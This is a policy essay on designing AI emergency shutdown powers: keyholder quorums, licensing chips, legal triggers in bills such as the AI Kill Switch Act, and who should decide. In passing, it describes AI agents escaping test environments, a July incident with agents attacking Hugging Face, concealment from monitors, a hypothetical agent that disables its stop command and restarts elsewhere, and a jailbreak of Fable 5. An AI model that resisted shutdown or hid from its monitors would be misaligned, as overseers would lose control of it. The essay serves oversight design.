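If anyone changes a word of the order, the check fails. An attacker who controls *k* − 1 holders still cannot produce a signature. The computation will take far less time than the holders need to read the evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Signatures* (2023) reports that a test of a FROST-based scheme with a threshold of 67 out of 100 signers ran in three seconds.

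A combined signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so the public cannot tell who approved an order. To make the holders accountable, a designer can have the machine check *k* separate signatures instead, but this also reveals to an angry government which holders refused to sign.

### The arithmetic, with and without independence

Suppose each of five keyholders has a 10% chance of approving a wrongful order, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least three approve it is

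10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

A single keyholder would approve an unjustified order 10% of the time. The same calculation gives the chance that a justified order fails because too few keyholders respond, if each is unreachable 10% of the time. Requiring more approvals makes the first error less likely and the second more likely, and requiring fewer does the reverse.

| Approvals needed to stop a system | Wrongful order goes through | Too few holders reachable |
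|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 1-of-5 rule in effect gives each of five parties a switch, so any of them can act alone on a safety concern. Someone will almost always respond to a real danger, but each extra switch adds another chance of a mistaken shutdown.

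These figures depend heavily on independence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one government controls all five holders, perhaps because it appointed them or can threaten them. The risk of a wrongful order is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%,

almost seven times as high. Adding four more holders and requiring five of nine would lower it only to 5.1% if the government could control the newcomers too. Keeping five holders but choosing them so that the chance of capture falls to 1% would lower it to 1.8%. Who the holders are therefore matters more than how many there are.

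### The internet's root key

The root zone is the top level of the system that turns internet names into network addresses. Its operator signs it so that computers can detect forgeries, and outside keyholders have helped guard the signing key since 2010. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that contains the key. If the devices fail, restoring a backup takes five of seven other people, who each hold a share of the key that encrypts the backup. The policy excludes anyone affiliated with the operator, with its parent body ICANN or with Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names the seven officers for each of two sites and the seven recovery holders, a total of 21 people from 17 countries.

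The two thresholds suit different risks. Officers activate the key in a guarded room in front of witnesses, but someone who rebuilt a backup might use it elsewhere unseen. The stricter rule is more likely to fail. If each holder is independently unavailable 10% of the time, the 3-of-7 rule fails about 0.02% of the time and the 5-of-7 rule 2.6%.

The operator usually holds four ceremonies a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and each typically covers three months of signing. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of the keyholders explains that outside witnesses help maintain public trust. Every officer's smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which the operator publishes. Protection depends less on secrecy than on locked boxes, whose keys the officers hold, and on the number of people watching.

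The operator can bypass the officers in an emergency. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe deposit boxes, while filming themselves, if the officers cannot attend before the current signatures expire. If neither site is usable, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it. The officers can therefore prevent secret misuse but not an open takeover by the operator. This trade-off is reasonable for the root zone, where expired signatures could make internet names stop working for many people.

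The root zone is a better model for guarding an AI shutdown key than for deciding when to use it. Its officers check that staff follow a script, and they rarely have to judge disputed evidence. The operator also only has to be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be far too slow in an emergency like the one in July.

### The two-person rule and coded locks

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to force it to the surface. Its captain thought war had started and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* recounts that firing it required the agreement of the three senior officers on board, and that one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

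In June of that year, President Kennedy had ordered technical controls on the 7,000 American nuclear weapons spread among NATO commands, where a single sentry might be the only guard between an ally's pilot and a loaded aircraft. Engineers were already developing a coded lock to go inside the weapon. Such locks, known as permissive action links in current U.S. Air Force doctrine, prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorised code.

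The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes the two-person rule, which requires at least two screened people who know the task to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Screening includes a security investigation, a medical evaluation and an interview. People with "Sigma 14" access know ways to defeat a weapon's controls, so a Department of Defense directive bars them from two-person teams that could reach a weapon. An AI shutdown system could likewise bar engineers who know its flaws from holding keys.

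These safeguards protect against a rogue officer but not against a rogue president. An American nuclear weapon must work whenever the President authorises its use, and the two officers who turn the launch keys have no vote on that decision. A shutdown system copied from this model would stop a disgruntled employee from misusing it, but a head of government could still use it against critics.

The nuclear record also shows that people can fail to check independently even without pressure from above. If five people each have a 10% chance of missing a mistake and check independently, all five should miss it once in 100,000 times. In 2007, American airmen loaded six live nuclear warheads onto a bomber by mistake and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana, and nobody noticed they were gone for 36 hours. Handlers had used an out-of-date schedule, the ground crew had not looked through the missiles'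 inspection windows, a control centre had not checked the serial numbers, and the navigator had inspected only the wing without live warheads. Anderson concludes that people who share a task rely on one another and slack off. Keyholders who all receive the same summary from one ministry might do the same. Each should have to record their own reasons before seeing how the others voted, although that would slow an urgent decision.

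### Who should hold the keys

Secret sharing can distinguish between kinds of holders. In Anderson's example, any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could arm a British weapon. A shutdown rule could similarly require three of five approvals, including at least one from outside the government.

Dividing keys among a minister, a judge and a legislator gives the decision to people who have public authority and can see secret evidence. It offers little protection if one party controls all three branches. Giving one key to the opposition would help, though an opposition party may try to embarrass the government by refusing a justified order.

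AI companies understand the systems and can often respond within minutes. But a company targeted for shutdown has a reason to refuse, while its competitors have a reason to approve. The companies also depend on the same government for contracts and export licences. In his offline licensing design, Petrie thought chip manufacturers should probably not decide on licences either, because fear of bad publicity might keep them from refusing one.

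A university laboratory or a civil liberties group has less to gain commercially and may be harder to capture along with the other keyholders. But its representative may lack clearance to see the evidence, and a government can cut a university's funding. A foreign keyholder is beyond the reach of local police but may want to protect its own companies or hold back a rival's. Few governments would let a foreigner block an emergency order at home. They might more readily accept a foreigner holding one of five keys, who could contribute an approval but could not block a stop alone.

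Suppose the five keyholders are a regulator, a judge, an opposition legislator, a university laboratory and an allied country's AI institute, and the government has captured the regulator and the judge. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it needs only one of the other three. If each has a 10% chance of approving a wrongful order, the government succeeds 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. A 4-of-5 rule cuts this to 2.8%, but 8.1% of the time too few holders can be reached. Giving each holder a deputy could reduce that to about 0.1% if deputies were as reachable as holders and their absences were independent, but an attacker would then have ten people to threaten or deceive instead of five.

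### When refusing is enough to shut a system down

A licence reverses the effect of a threshold, because requiring more holders to approve each renewal makes shutdown easier. If *k* of *n* holders must approve, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can shut the system down by refusing. Under a 4-of-5 renewal rule, for example, two holders can shut it down.

| Rule | Holders needed to shut the system down | Holders needed to keep it running | If nobody answers |
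|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 must approve a stop | 4 | 2 | It keeps running |
| 4 of 5 must approve renewal | 2 | 4 | It stops |
| 2 of 5 must approve renewal | 4 | 2 | It stops |
| 1 of 5 must approve renewal | 5 | 1 | It stops |

If each holder has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a 4-of-5 renewal fails 8.1% of the time. Over twelve monthly renewals, the chance of at least one failure is 64% if the months are independent. If each holder also has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a stop, a 4-of-5 stop rule causes a wrongful shutdown only 0.046% of the time.

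Lowering the renewal threshold to two restores the balance of votes, but the system still shuts down if no one votes. If a war, a strike or a broken network prevents every keyholder from voting, only a system that is on by default keeps running. However, an attacker who wants a dangerous default-on system to keep running can try to stop its keyholders from voting.

The owner of a smuggled chip can block any shutdown command, so the chip must be designed to stop unless it keeps receiving permission, as Petrie (2025) proposes in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. That reasoning does not apply to a model that a known company hosts in a known data centre. A sensible law would let hosted models run by default and require many keyholders to agree before stopping one. It would require renewed permission only for chips that smugglers might take, and only a few keyholders would need to approve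 each renewal.

### Proposals for AI chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes that several parties could use digital votes and vetoes to control the "start switch" for risky training runs. It compares this to the locks on nuclear weapons and calls it speculative, perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. It also warns that every party with a veto could gain enormous power over technical progress. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a similar control among the features that chip-producing states could require under an international agreement. Both proposals control whether a run can start, so a party can block one simply by withholding its approval.

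*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) contains the most detailed plan. Its flexHEG chips would check their own work against an agreed set of rules. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each version would expire after a period such as three months, but a majority could extend it. If extensions also needed unanimity, one approver could threaten to let everybody's chips lock unless it got its way.

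A majority rule does not remove that threat. With only three approvers, any two could make demands of the third by refusing an extension. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider letting small clusters run any computation even after the rules expire, which they compare to a bill of rights. They admit that early versions could hardly include this. For ordinary operating licences, they suggest a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so all of those states would have to refuse before someone's chips were disabled. But a single sympathetic state could then keep a smuggler's chips running.

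Designers must also decide who may change the threshold. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could require different approvers, and note that an update might change the rules for accepting later ones. A quorum could use such an update to abolish the quorum requirement, so changes to these rules should require the most approvals.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that proposals for international control of computing depend on mechanisms, such as enforcement built into chips, that are not yet good enough for governments to rely on. The same mathematics could protect a model's weights by splitting the key that decrypts them. OpenAI encrypted its research prototype after the July incident, and requiring three of five keyholders to unlock such a model would prevent a single executive from reviving it. This method controls starting a model much better than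 stopping one, because once the holders had unlocked the weights and loaded them onto chips, the model could keep running without their consent.

### How a quorum can fail

Governments can coerce keyholders. Publishing their names, as IANA does, lets the public check who they are, but it also gives the police a list of people to arrest. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state that could appoint several representatives would force them to vote as a bloc, so three keys in one country may protect no better than one. Keyholders in other countries are the best protection, as long as the domestic ones cannot reach the threshold alone.

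A government might also order each keyholder to sign and forbid them to tell anyone. To counter this, the machines could reject any order that does not appear in a public log kept in several countries. If publishing an order's text would help an attacker, the log could show only a digital fingerprint of it at first and the text later. Journalists would then know that an order existed, but not yet whom it targeted.

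Keyholders can also use secrecy to evade restrictions. Aarne and Petrie describe approvers who agree to stricter rules and then secretly sign an extension of the old rules for some of their own data centres. They suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting versions.

Lost keys do more damage in a default-off system. If three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme lose their shares, nobody can order a stop or renew a licence. A hosted model would keep running, but chips that need licences would shut down for good. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each backup gives a thief another target. The root zone's operator makes every recovery holder prove once a year that they still have their share, which is an easy way to discover a loss in time.

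Replacing a keyholder securely is difficult. Petrie's embedded design builds the public key into the chip's circuits, so nobody can change it after manufacture. New holders can receive fresh shares of the matching private key, but if enough former holders have kept their old shares, they can still combine those shares to use the key. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the number of chips affected.

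Finally, a quorum rule works only on machines that check for the keyholders' signatures. A company's engineers must be able to stop their own model without asking five outsiders, so a minister could bypass the keyholders by phoning the company. The law should therefore forbid officials from requesting a shutdown without the required signatures, and make companies record who asked for each stop.

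## Writing the conditions for an emergency order

Keyholders who receive a proposed shutdown order need a rule to compare it with. If the law allows orders "in an emergency" and leaves it there, five independent people can only vote on how alarmed they feel. The rule they need is a trigger, meaning the event or finding that a law requires before anyone may give an emergency order. A usable trigger has five parts:

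- an event that people can observe, such as an agent continuing to run after its operator told it to stop;
- a severity threshold, so that trivial events do not open the power;
- a standard of evidence, which fixes how sure the official must be and what the official has to show;
- a link between the danger and the measure, so that a real incident in one place cannot justify an unrelated shutdown somewhere else;
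- a list of purposes for which nobody may give an order.

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, lists four kinds of event and sets a severity threshold for one of them. It requires proportionate action, but it sets no standard of evidence and does not prohibit any purposes.

### Which companies the House bill covers

The bill's thresholds are $100 million worth of computing power to develop a system and $500 million in revenue from that system in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

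Both thresholds have gaps. The revenue must come "from such technology". If that means the particular system, a model released in March has no revenue from the year before, so the law would not cover it in its first months, when its developer knows least about it. If the phrase means all of the company's large systems together, the gap mostly disappears, and the drafters should specify that meaning. The computing threshold depends on current cloud prices, so a system can fall below it without becoming any safer. If prices halved, a system that costs $150 million to develop today would cost $75 million and the law would no longer cover it.

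The Secretary of Homeland Security could repair both gaps, because the bill requires the Secretary to update the definitions within 90 days and every year thereafter. The same power makes function creep easier. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, national security and the capabilities of the systems, but may also consider any other factor that seems relevant, and the bill sets no minimum for the thresholds. A later Secretary could extend the law to a newspaper's chatbot if the newspaper charged for it. California was more careful in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier models. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the state's technology department may advise the Legislature on redefining the scope, which leaves the change to elected members.

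### Four kinds of incident

The Secretary may give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred.

| Covered incident | Harm required | How an official might stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a system | None | Nothing requires the AI to do the interfering, so a company lawyer who delays compliance might count |
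| Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | The damage might include business lost to a strike that a chatbot helped plan |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None | A model that leaves a step out of its activity log might count |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues an unintended goal | None | A chatbot that mocks a minister against its developer's instructions might count |

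The drafters had good reason to require no harm for three of the four, because a system that hides from its monitors is a warning, and it would be perverse to wait for ten deaths before acting on it. But small failures of this kind are becoming common. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), the California governor's office referred in November to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere.

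A trigger that incidents meet every month hardly limits anybody. Suppose qualifying incidents happen at a company at random, *r* times a year, and each lets the government give an order during the next *d* days. On any given day, the chance that the power is available is

1 − *e*^(−*rd*/365).

With a 14-day window, the power is available about 37% of the time if incidents happen once a month, and less than 1% of the time if they happen once every five years. The House bill sets no window, so an official could cite a small incident from months earlier.

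For unintended conduct, the bill has the opposite fault, because the Secretary must wait until the deaths or losses have happened. Its supporters describe a power to act earlier. Rep. Ted Lieu's office presents it as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", and Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation describes acting on "a credible risk". In the bill's text, a credible risk matters only to the abilities that companies must maintain. To act before a disaster they foresaw, the Secretary would have to call it a loss of control. Stretching that category, even for a good reason, would set a precedent that a dishonest official could use.

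The exclusion for testing is also unclear. It covers red-teaming, which the bill defines as adversarial testing in a controlled environment, and "other structured testing", which it does not define. A government lawyer could argue that OpenAI's tests in July stopped being controlled once the agents reached the internet, and OpenAI's lawyer would reply that they were still structured. A better exclusion would depend on whether the effects stayed inside the test environment.

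### What an order could demand

After a covered incident, the Secretary may order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". The order may require a company to use any of the abilities it must maintain, including the ability to suspend a user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or merely the service's terms. Together, these clauses could let the Secretary respond to an AI agent's misbehaviour in Ohio by ordering a company to suspend an activist in Oregon whose march has no permit.

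The proportionality clause is the only obstacle to an order suspending someone uninvolved in the incident. A judge would probably find such an order disproportionate, but the bill never requires evidence connecting the person to the incident. The test also omits severity and the number of people an order would affect. The Secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when deciding what companies have to build, but does not have to consider it when ordering them to use what they built.

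The list of permitted actions is open-ended, so the Secretary could order something milder, such as slowing the system or disabling one capability. But an official could also demand a measure the drafters never listed, such as changing what the model tells people about the government.

Companies would rarely resist an emergency order, because disobeying one could cost up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. At that rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after 25 days, and asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order. The bill does protect users from being cut off secretly by requiring the company to notify them as far as practicable, so a journalist whose access was suspended would at least learn that the government was responsible. The company must also preserve the model's weights and the records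 of its activity. Those records help investigators, but they may include what the journalist asked.

### How other texts define an emergency

State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials to study a "kill switch" that an independent organisation would check continuously. Governor Gavin Newsom released the resulting recommendations, which four outside experts helped produce, on 18 November. Under the recommendations, developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. A 2025 version of SB 53 only required them to disclose whether they could, according to a California State Assembly analysis. State officials could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, CalMatters reported in Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra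 has promised to pursue legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Senators discussed a duty of care under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026), but the talks had stalled without an agreement by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined a bipartisan House proposal, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy,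 Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It had become a discussion draft by 4 December, when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared it with Senator Adam Schiff's new MONITOR Act.

Anthropic has shown legislators its own draft AI safety bill. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms.

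| Text | What would permit an order | What officials could do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Order any proportionate action | In a House committee |
| California recommendations | An emergency in which a company refuses to contain its system | Order an immediate shutdown | Recommendations; legislators could propose bills from 7 December |
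| SAFE AI Act | A model poses "a serious and immediate danger" | Order a halt | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Officials consider a model unsafe | Block the model | Talks stalled in September |
| MONITOR Act | No trigger needed, because release requires approval | Withhold approval | New Senate bill |
| Anthropic's draft | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Block a model's release or use | Shown to legislators |
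| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission considers a measure "necessary and appropriate" | Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines for refusal | Law; applies from 2 August 2026 |

The American bills may soon have to be reintroduced. Those on kill switches were still in committee as legislators prepared for the new Congress in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and bills not passed by then lapse.

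Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, objects that California's "emergency" and the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement and cannot be measured. This is true, though legislators can hardly avoid such words altogether. "Immediate" at least prevents an official from relying on what a model might do in two years. The bigger problem is that the person applying these words in a crisis may not know what evidence is enough.

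Anthropic's draft comes closest to setting a measurable condition. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The company has an interest in a high threshold, and its damage figure is ten times the House bill's. But its draft allows officials to act on expected harm, while the House bill's harm test requires harm that has already happened. If a cyberattack were likely to kill 30 people, the Secretary could act under the House bill's harm test after the tenth death. Under Anthropic's draft, officials could never act on that risk to life alone.

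The European text is already law and gives officials much more room. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may ask for measures to reduce it. That condition does not cover withdrawal or recall, which do far more damage. They are in a separate clause, which requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. The Act's definition of systemic risk also includes negative effects on "society as a whole", which an official could apply to almost any popular chatbot. Officials may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, but they do not have to.

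Licensing can block a model's release without any trigger. Under the MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval, so an official could punish the developer by delaying the decision, as with chip licences. A licensing law therefore needs published grounds for refusal and a deadline for decisions. If the official misses the deadline, the model should count as approved, or the developer should at least be able to go to court.

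### A model trigger

The clauses below use the House bill's figures for harm, which a legislature could change without altering the structure.

1. *Event.* An official may order a measure only if an AI system has done at least one of the following, and the effects did not stay inside a test: continued or restarted after its operator told it to stop; entered computers or obtained credentials or model weights without permission; given someone specific and substantial help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attack; or directly caused death or physical destruction.
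2. *Severity.* The event must have caused, or pose a real and imminent risk of causing, at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Losses from strikes, protests, boycotts, news reports or falling share prices do not count. An order that stops only the agent involved does not have to meet this threshold.
3. *Evidence.* The official must set out in writing the technical evidence that the event probably happened. An order affecting people who had no part in the event requires clear and convincing evidence. If an order relies on what a model can do, an independent tester must have reproduced the result.
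4. *Link.* The order must name the system, explain how the measure would interrupt the danger, and explain why anything narrower would fail. It may suspend an account only if evidence ties that account to the event. It may not single out one model for an ability that other available models share.
5. *Forbidden purposes.* Nobody may give, request or threaten an order because of opinions that a user, developer or model has expressed, to influence an election, protest, strike, news report or court case, or to gain an advantage in a contract dispute. If there is credible evidence of such a purpose, the order stands only if the official proves that the same order would have followed without it.

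The standard of evidence applies to facts, not forecasts. An official would have to show that an agent holds a hospital's passwords, but not that patients will certainly die. How likely the harm must be depends on the measure ordered. If a wrongful stop would do a third as much harm as a missed one, the formula for weighing the two requires a risk above 25%. The official should write down both estimates of harm. A dishonest official could still exaggerate the danger, but would have to start from a fact that people can check.

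The clause on purposes is the hardest to enforce, though the record in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that memos and timing can reveal a bad motive. American courts use a similar test in retaliation cases, where an official can win by proving that the decision would have been the same anyway. The clause would also burden honest officials, because politicians often criticise AI companies, and a minister who had recently insulted one would have to defend any later order against it. That is a reason to give the decision to someone other than a minister.

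### Three cases

Suppose a shipping company tells its agent to stop ordering fuel. The agent disables the stop command and restarts on another server, but nobody has been hurt. Under the House bill, this is interference with a shutdown instruction, so the Secretary could act at once and could also stop the underlying model for every customer, subject only to proportionality. Under the model trigger, an official could immediately order the company to stop this agent, but would need clear evidence of a real risk of serious harm to stop the model for everybody. But if the flaw exists in every copy, other agents will keep running while officials gather that evidence. The same resistance in several unrelated accounts would be strong evidence of a shared flaw, and rapid incident reporting would reveal it sooner.

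In the second case, dockworkers use a chatbot to write leaflets and plan picket shifts. The strike closes a port, and importers lose $120 million. A hostile Secretary could argue that the developer never intended its model to help close a port, and that the losses exceed the House bill's $100 million threshold. The argument is weak, because the workers caused the losses and the chatbot did what they asked. But the order would take effect before a court could reject the argument. The Secretary might also wait for an unrelated incident involving the same model, then name the organisers as people who pose a risk of "a violation of law".

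The model trigger blocks both routes. Writing a leaflet is not a listed event, strike losses do not count as damage, and an unrelated incident cannot justify suspending the organisers. If one striker asked for and received detailed help from the chatbot with an attack on the port's computers, an official who met the severity and evidence tests could order that striker's account closed, but the other workers would keep theirs.

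The third case resembles the dispute over Fable 5. A company's researchers find a jailbreak in a competitor's model. Officials believe it could help criminals write cyber weapons, but the developer insists that other public models can do the same. Lieu's office presents the House bill as an answer to systems with "insufficient guardrails", but none of the bill's covered incidents matches that description. The researchers' work may also count as structured testing, which the bill excludes. The Secretary would have to wait for an attacker to use the jailbreak or argue that a jailbroken model pursues an unintended goal. No severity threshold would apply if that argument succeeded. If it failed, Commerce could go back to its export letters, because the bill doesn't change that power.

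Under the model trigger, a demonstration alone would not justify an order either, because nobody outside a test has received help with an attack. Officials could share the finding and ask the developer to repair the flaw, but they could not threaten a shutdown. If someone then used the jailbreak in a real attack, an independent tester would try the same requests on several models. If only this model gave the help, and that help created a real risk of ten deaths, officials could disable the relevant ability, or even the whole model, until the developer fixed the flaw. If five models gave the same help, officials would have to act against all five, because otherwise every developer could defend a dangerous product by pointing to its competitors.

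The model trigger is therefore stricter than many safety advocates would want. A legislature could let officials act on an independently reproduced demonstration before any attack, if they first gave the developer a short deadline to repair the flaw. This would catch some dangers earlier, but it would also allow orders based on disputed forecasts.

### Dangers missing from the list

A precise trigger can miss a danger its drafters did not foresee. The House bill already fits the July incident badly, and Anthropic's draft names biological weapons but not chemical ones. The California Legislature's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require new legislation. But an AI system could do serious harm within hours, and new legislation may take years to pass.

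Drafters can solve part of the problem by describing the harm rather than the method. A clause about agents that leave messages on a package server would be out of date within months, while one about entering computers without permission would cover methods that nobody has invented yet. This works less well for harms that are hard to observe, such as a model slowly corrupting scientific records or persuading thousands of people to hand over their savings.

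For those cases, a legislature could add a reserve clause covering unlisted events as severe as the listed ones. It would allow only a brief pause and require more approvals than an ordinary order. The clauses on evidence, link and forbidden purposes would still apply. If the legislature did not add the new danger to the list within a fixed period, officials could not use the reserve clause for it again. A dishonest government could still falsely claim that an event was new and severe, so the clause would bring back some of the risk of abuse that the list removed. But without it, officials facing a real and unfamiliar danger would probably stretch an export law again.

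A vague trigger would not have helped in July either, because OpenAI had not recognised what its agents were doing. A legislature can define reportable incidents much more broadly than grounds for a shutdown, because an unnecessary report takes some staff time, while an unnecessary shutdown may cut off a service that millions of people use. California's recommendations would shorten the reporting deadline for most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and keep a 24-hour deadline for "imminent catastrophic risks", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, another House proposal, would extend reporting to deception by models and penalise companies for near misses, Bureau of AI reports. With broad reporting rules, officials would learn of events that fit no category early enough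 for legislators to revise the list.

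## Deciding who may give the order

However carefully a legislature words a trigger, someone has to decide whether an event has met it. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act names the Secretary of Homeland Security, but the same Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the measure and hear the company's request for reconsideration.

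### Five jobs in one office

An emergency stop involves five jobs: detecting the incident, judging whether the evidence meets the legal test, ordering a measure, carrying it out, and reviewing the order afterwards. Giving any two of them to the same office makes a particular kind of abuse easier.

| Jobs combined | What a dishonest office could do |
|---|---|
| Detecting and judging | Search only for faults at a company it dislikes, then confirm its own suspicions |
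| Detecting and ordering | Save up a finding until an order is politically useful |
| Detecting and carrying out | Cut off a user and record the outage as a technical fault |
| Detecting and reviewing | Ignore new evidence that an earlier order was a mistake |
| Judging and ordering | Choose the target first and write the evidence to fit |
| Judging and carrying out | Cut off more people than the order names, then certify that this was necessary |
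| Judging and reviewing | Uphold its own finding on appeal |
| Ordering and carrying out | Stop a system before anyone outside knows |
| Ordering and reviewing | Keep extending its own order |
| Carrying out and reviewing | Report that service is back when some users are still cut off |

In the dispute over Fable 5, Amazon detected the problem and Anthropic carried out the order, but the Commerce Department did the other three jobs. The public learned of the order quickly because a company had to carry it out. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, officials could not have acted first and written their justification later if another body had needed to approve the evidence.

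Separation takes time. If it adds eight hours to every justified order, and a real incident does $5 million of damage an hour, each justified order costs an extra $40 million. If a wrongful shutdown costs $200 million, separation is worth the delay only if it prevents at least one wrongful shutdown for every five justified orders. The delay matters less if the company can pause its own system while others examine the evidence. The July attack on Hugging Face unfolded over about two days, so a decision within eight hours could still have prevented much of the damage.

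Some companies want to shut systems down without waiting for a person. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe cases. Such a program would carry out every step except review. That is reasonable for a company's own research agents, where a false alarm wastes a few hours of work. If a government used one to shut down public services, it would bypass the officials and engineers who might refuse an unlawful order.

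### Grounding aircraft

Aviation already divides some of these jobs. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Transportation Department, can ground a type of aircraft only if it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, investigates accidents and publishes recommendations, but it cannot ground aircraft. It also hears appeals when the FAA suspends an airline's or a pilot's certificate. If the FAA makes a suspension take effect immediately, the holder can ask the board to review that decision, and the board must rule within five days.

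The system can work quickly. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day the FAA grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel, leaving other 737s in service. On 24 January it approved an inspection procedure, and airlines could return each aircraft to service once it passed.

The FAA was slower after two crashes of the 737 MAX 8 killed 346 people. After the first, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The second crash was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the aircraft the next day and Europe the day after that, while the FAA said it had found no basis for doing so. Boeing's chief executive called President Trump to vouch for the aircraft. On 13 March the FAA grounded it, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site, and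 Trump announced the decision himself.

The new data gave the FAA a valid reason to change its mind, and nobody has shown that the telephone call delayed the decision. But the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking before it certified the 737 MAX, so grounding the plane meant admitting a mistake. An AI regulator that approves models before release would have the same difficulty. Foreign regulators helped because they could reach their own conclusions and publish them.

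### Shutting down reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) combines more of these jobs. It licenses American reactors, inspects them and can order one to shut down immediately. The operator can ask the NRC's own hearing judges to suspend the order while they hear the case, on the grounds that it rests on suspicion or error instead of adequate evidence, and can later go to court. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

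In autumn 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had cracks, and drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of the year. The NRC let the owner keep it running until February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown partly to spare the owner expense. The commissioners had fixed terms and legal protection from dismissal, but these did not protect the agency from the influence of the industry it regulated.

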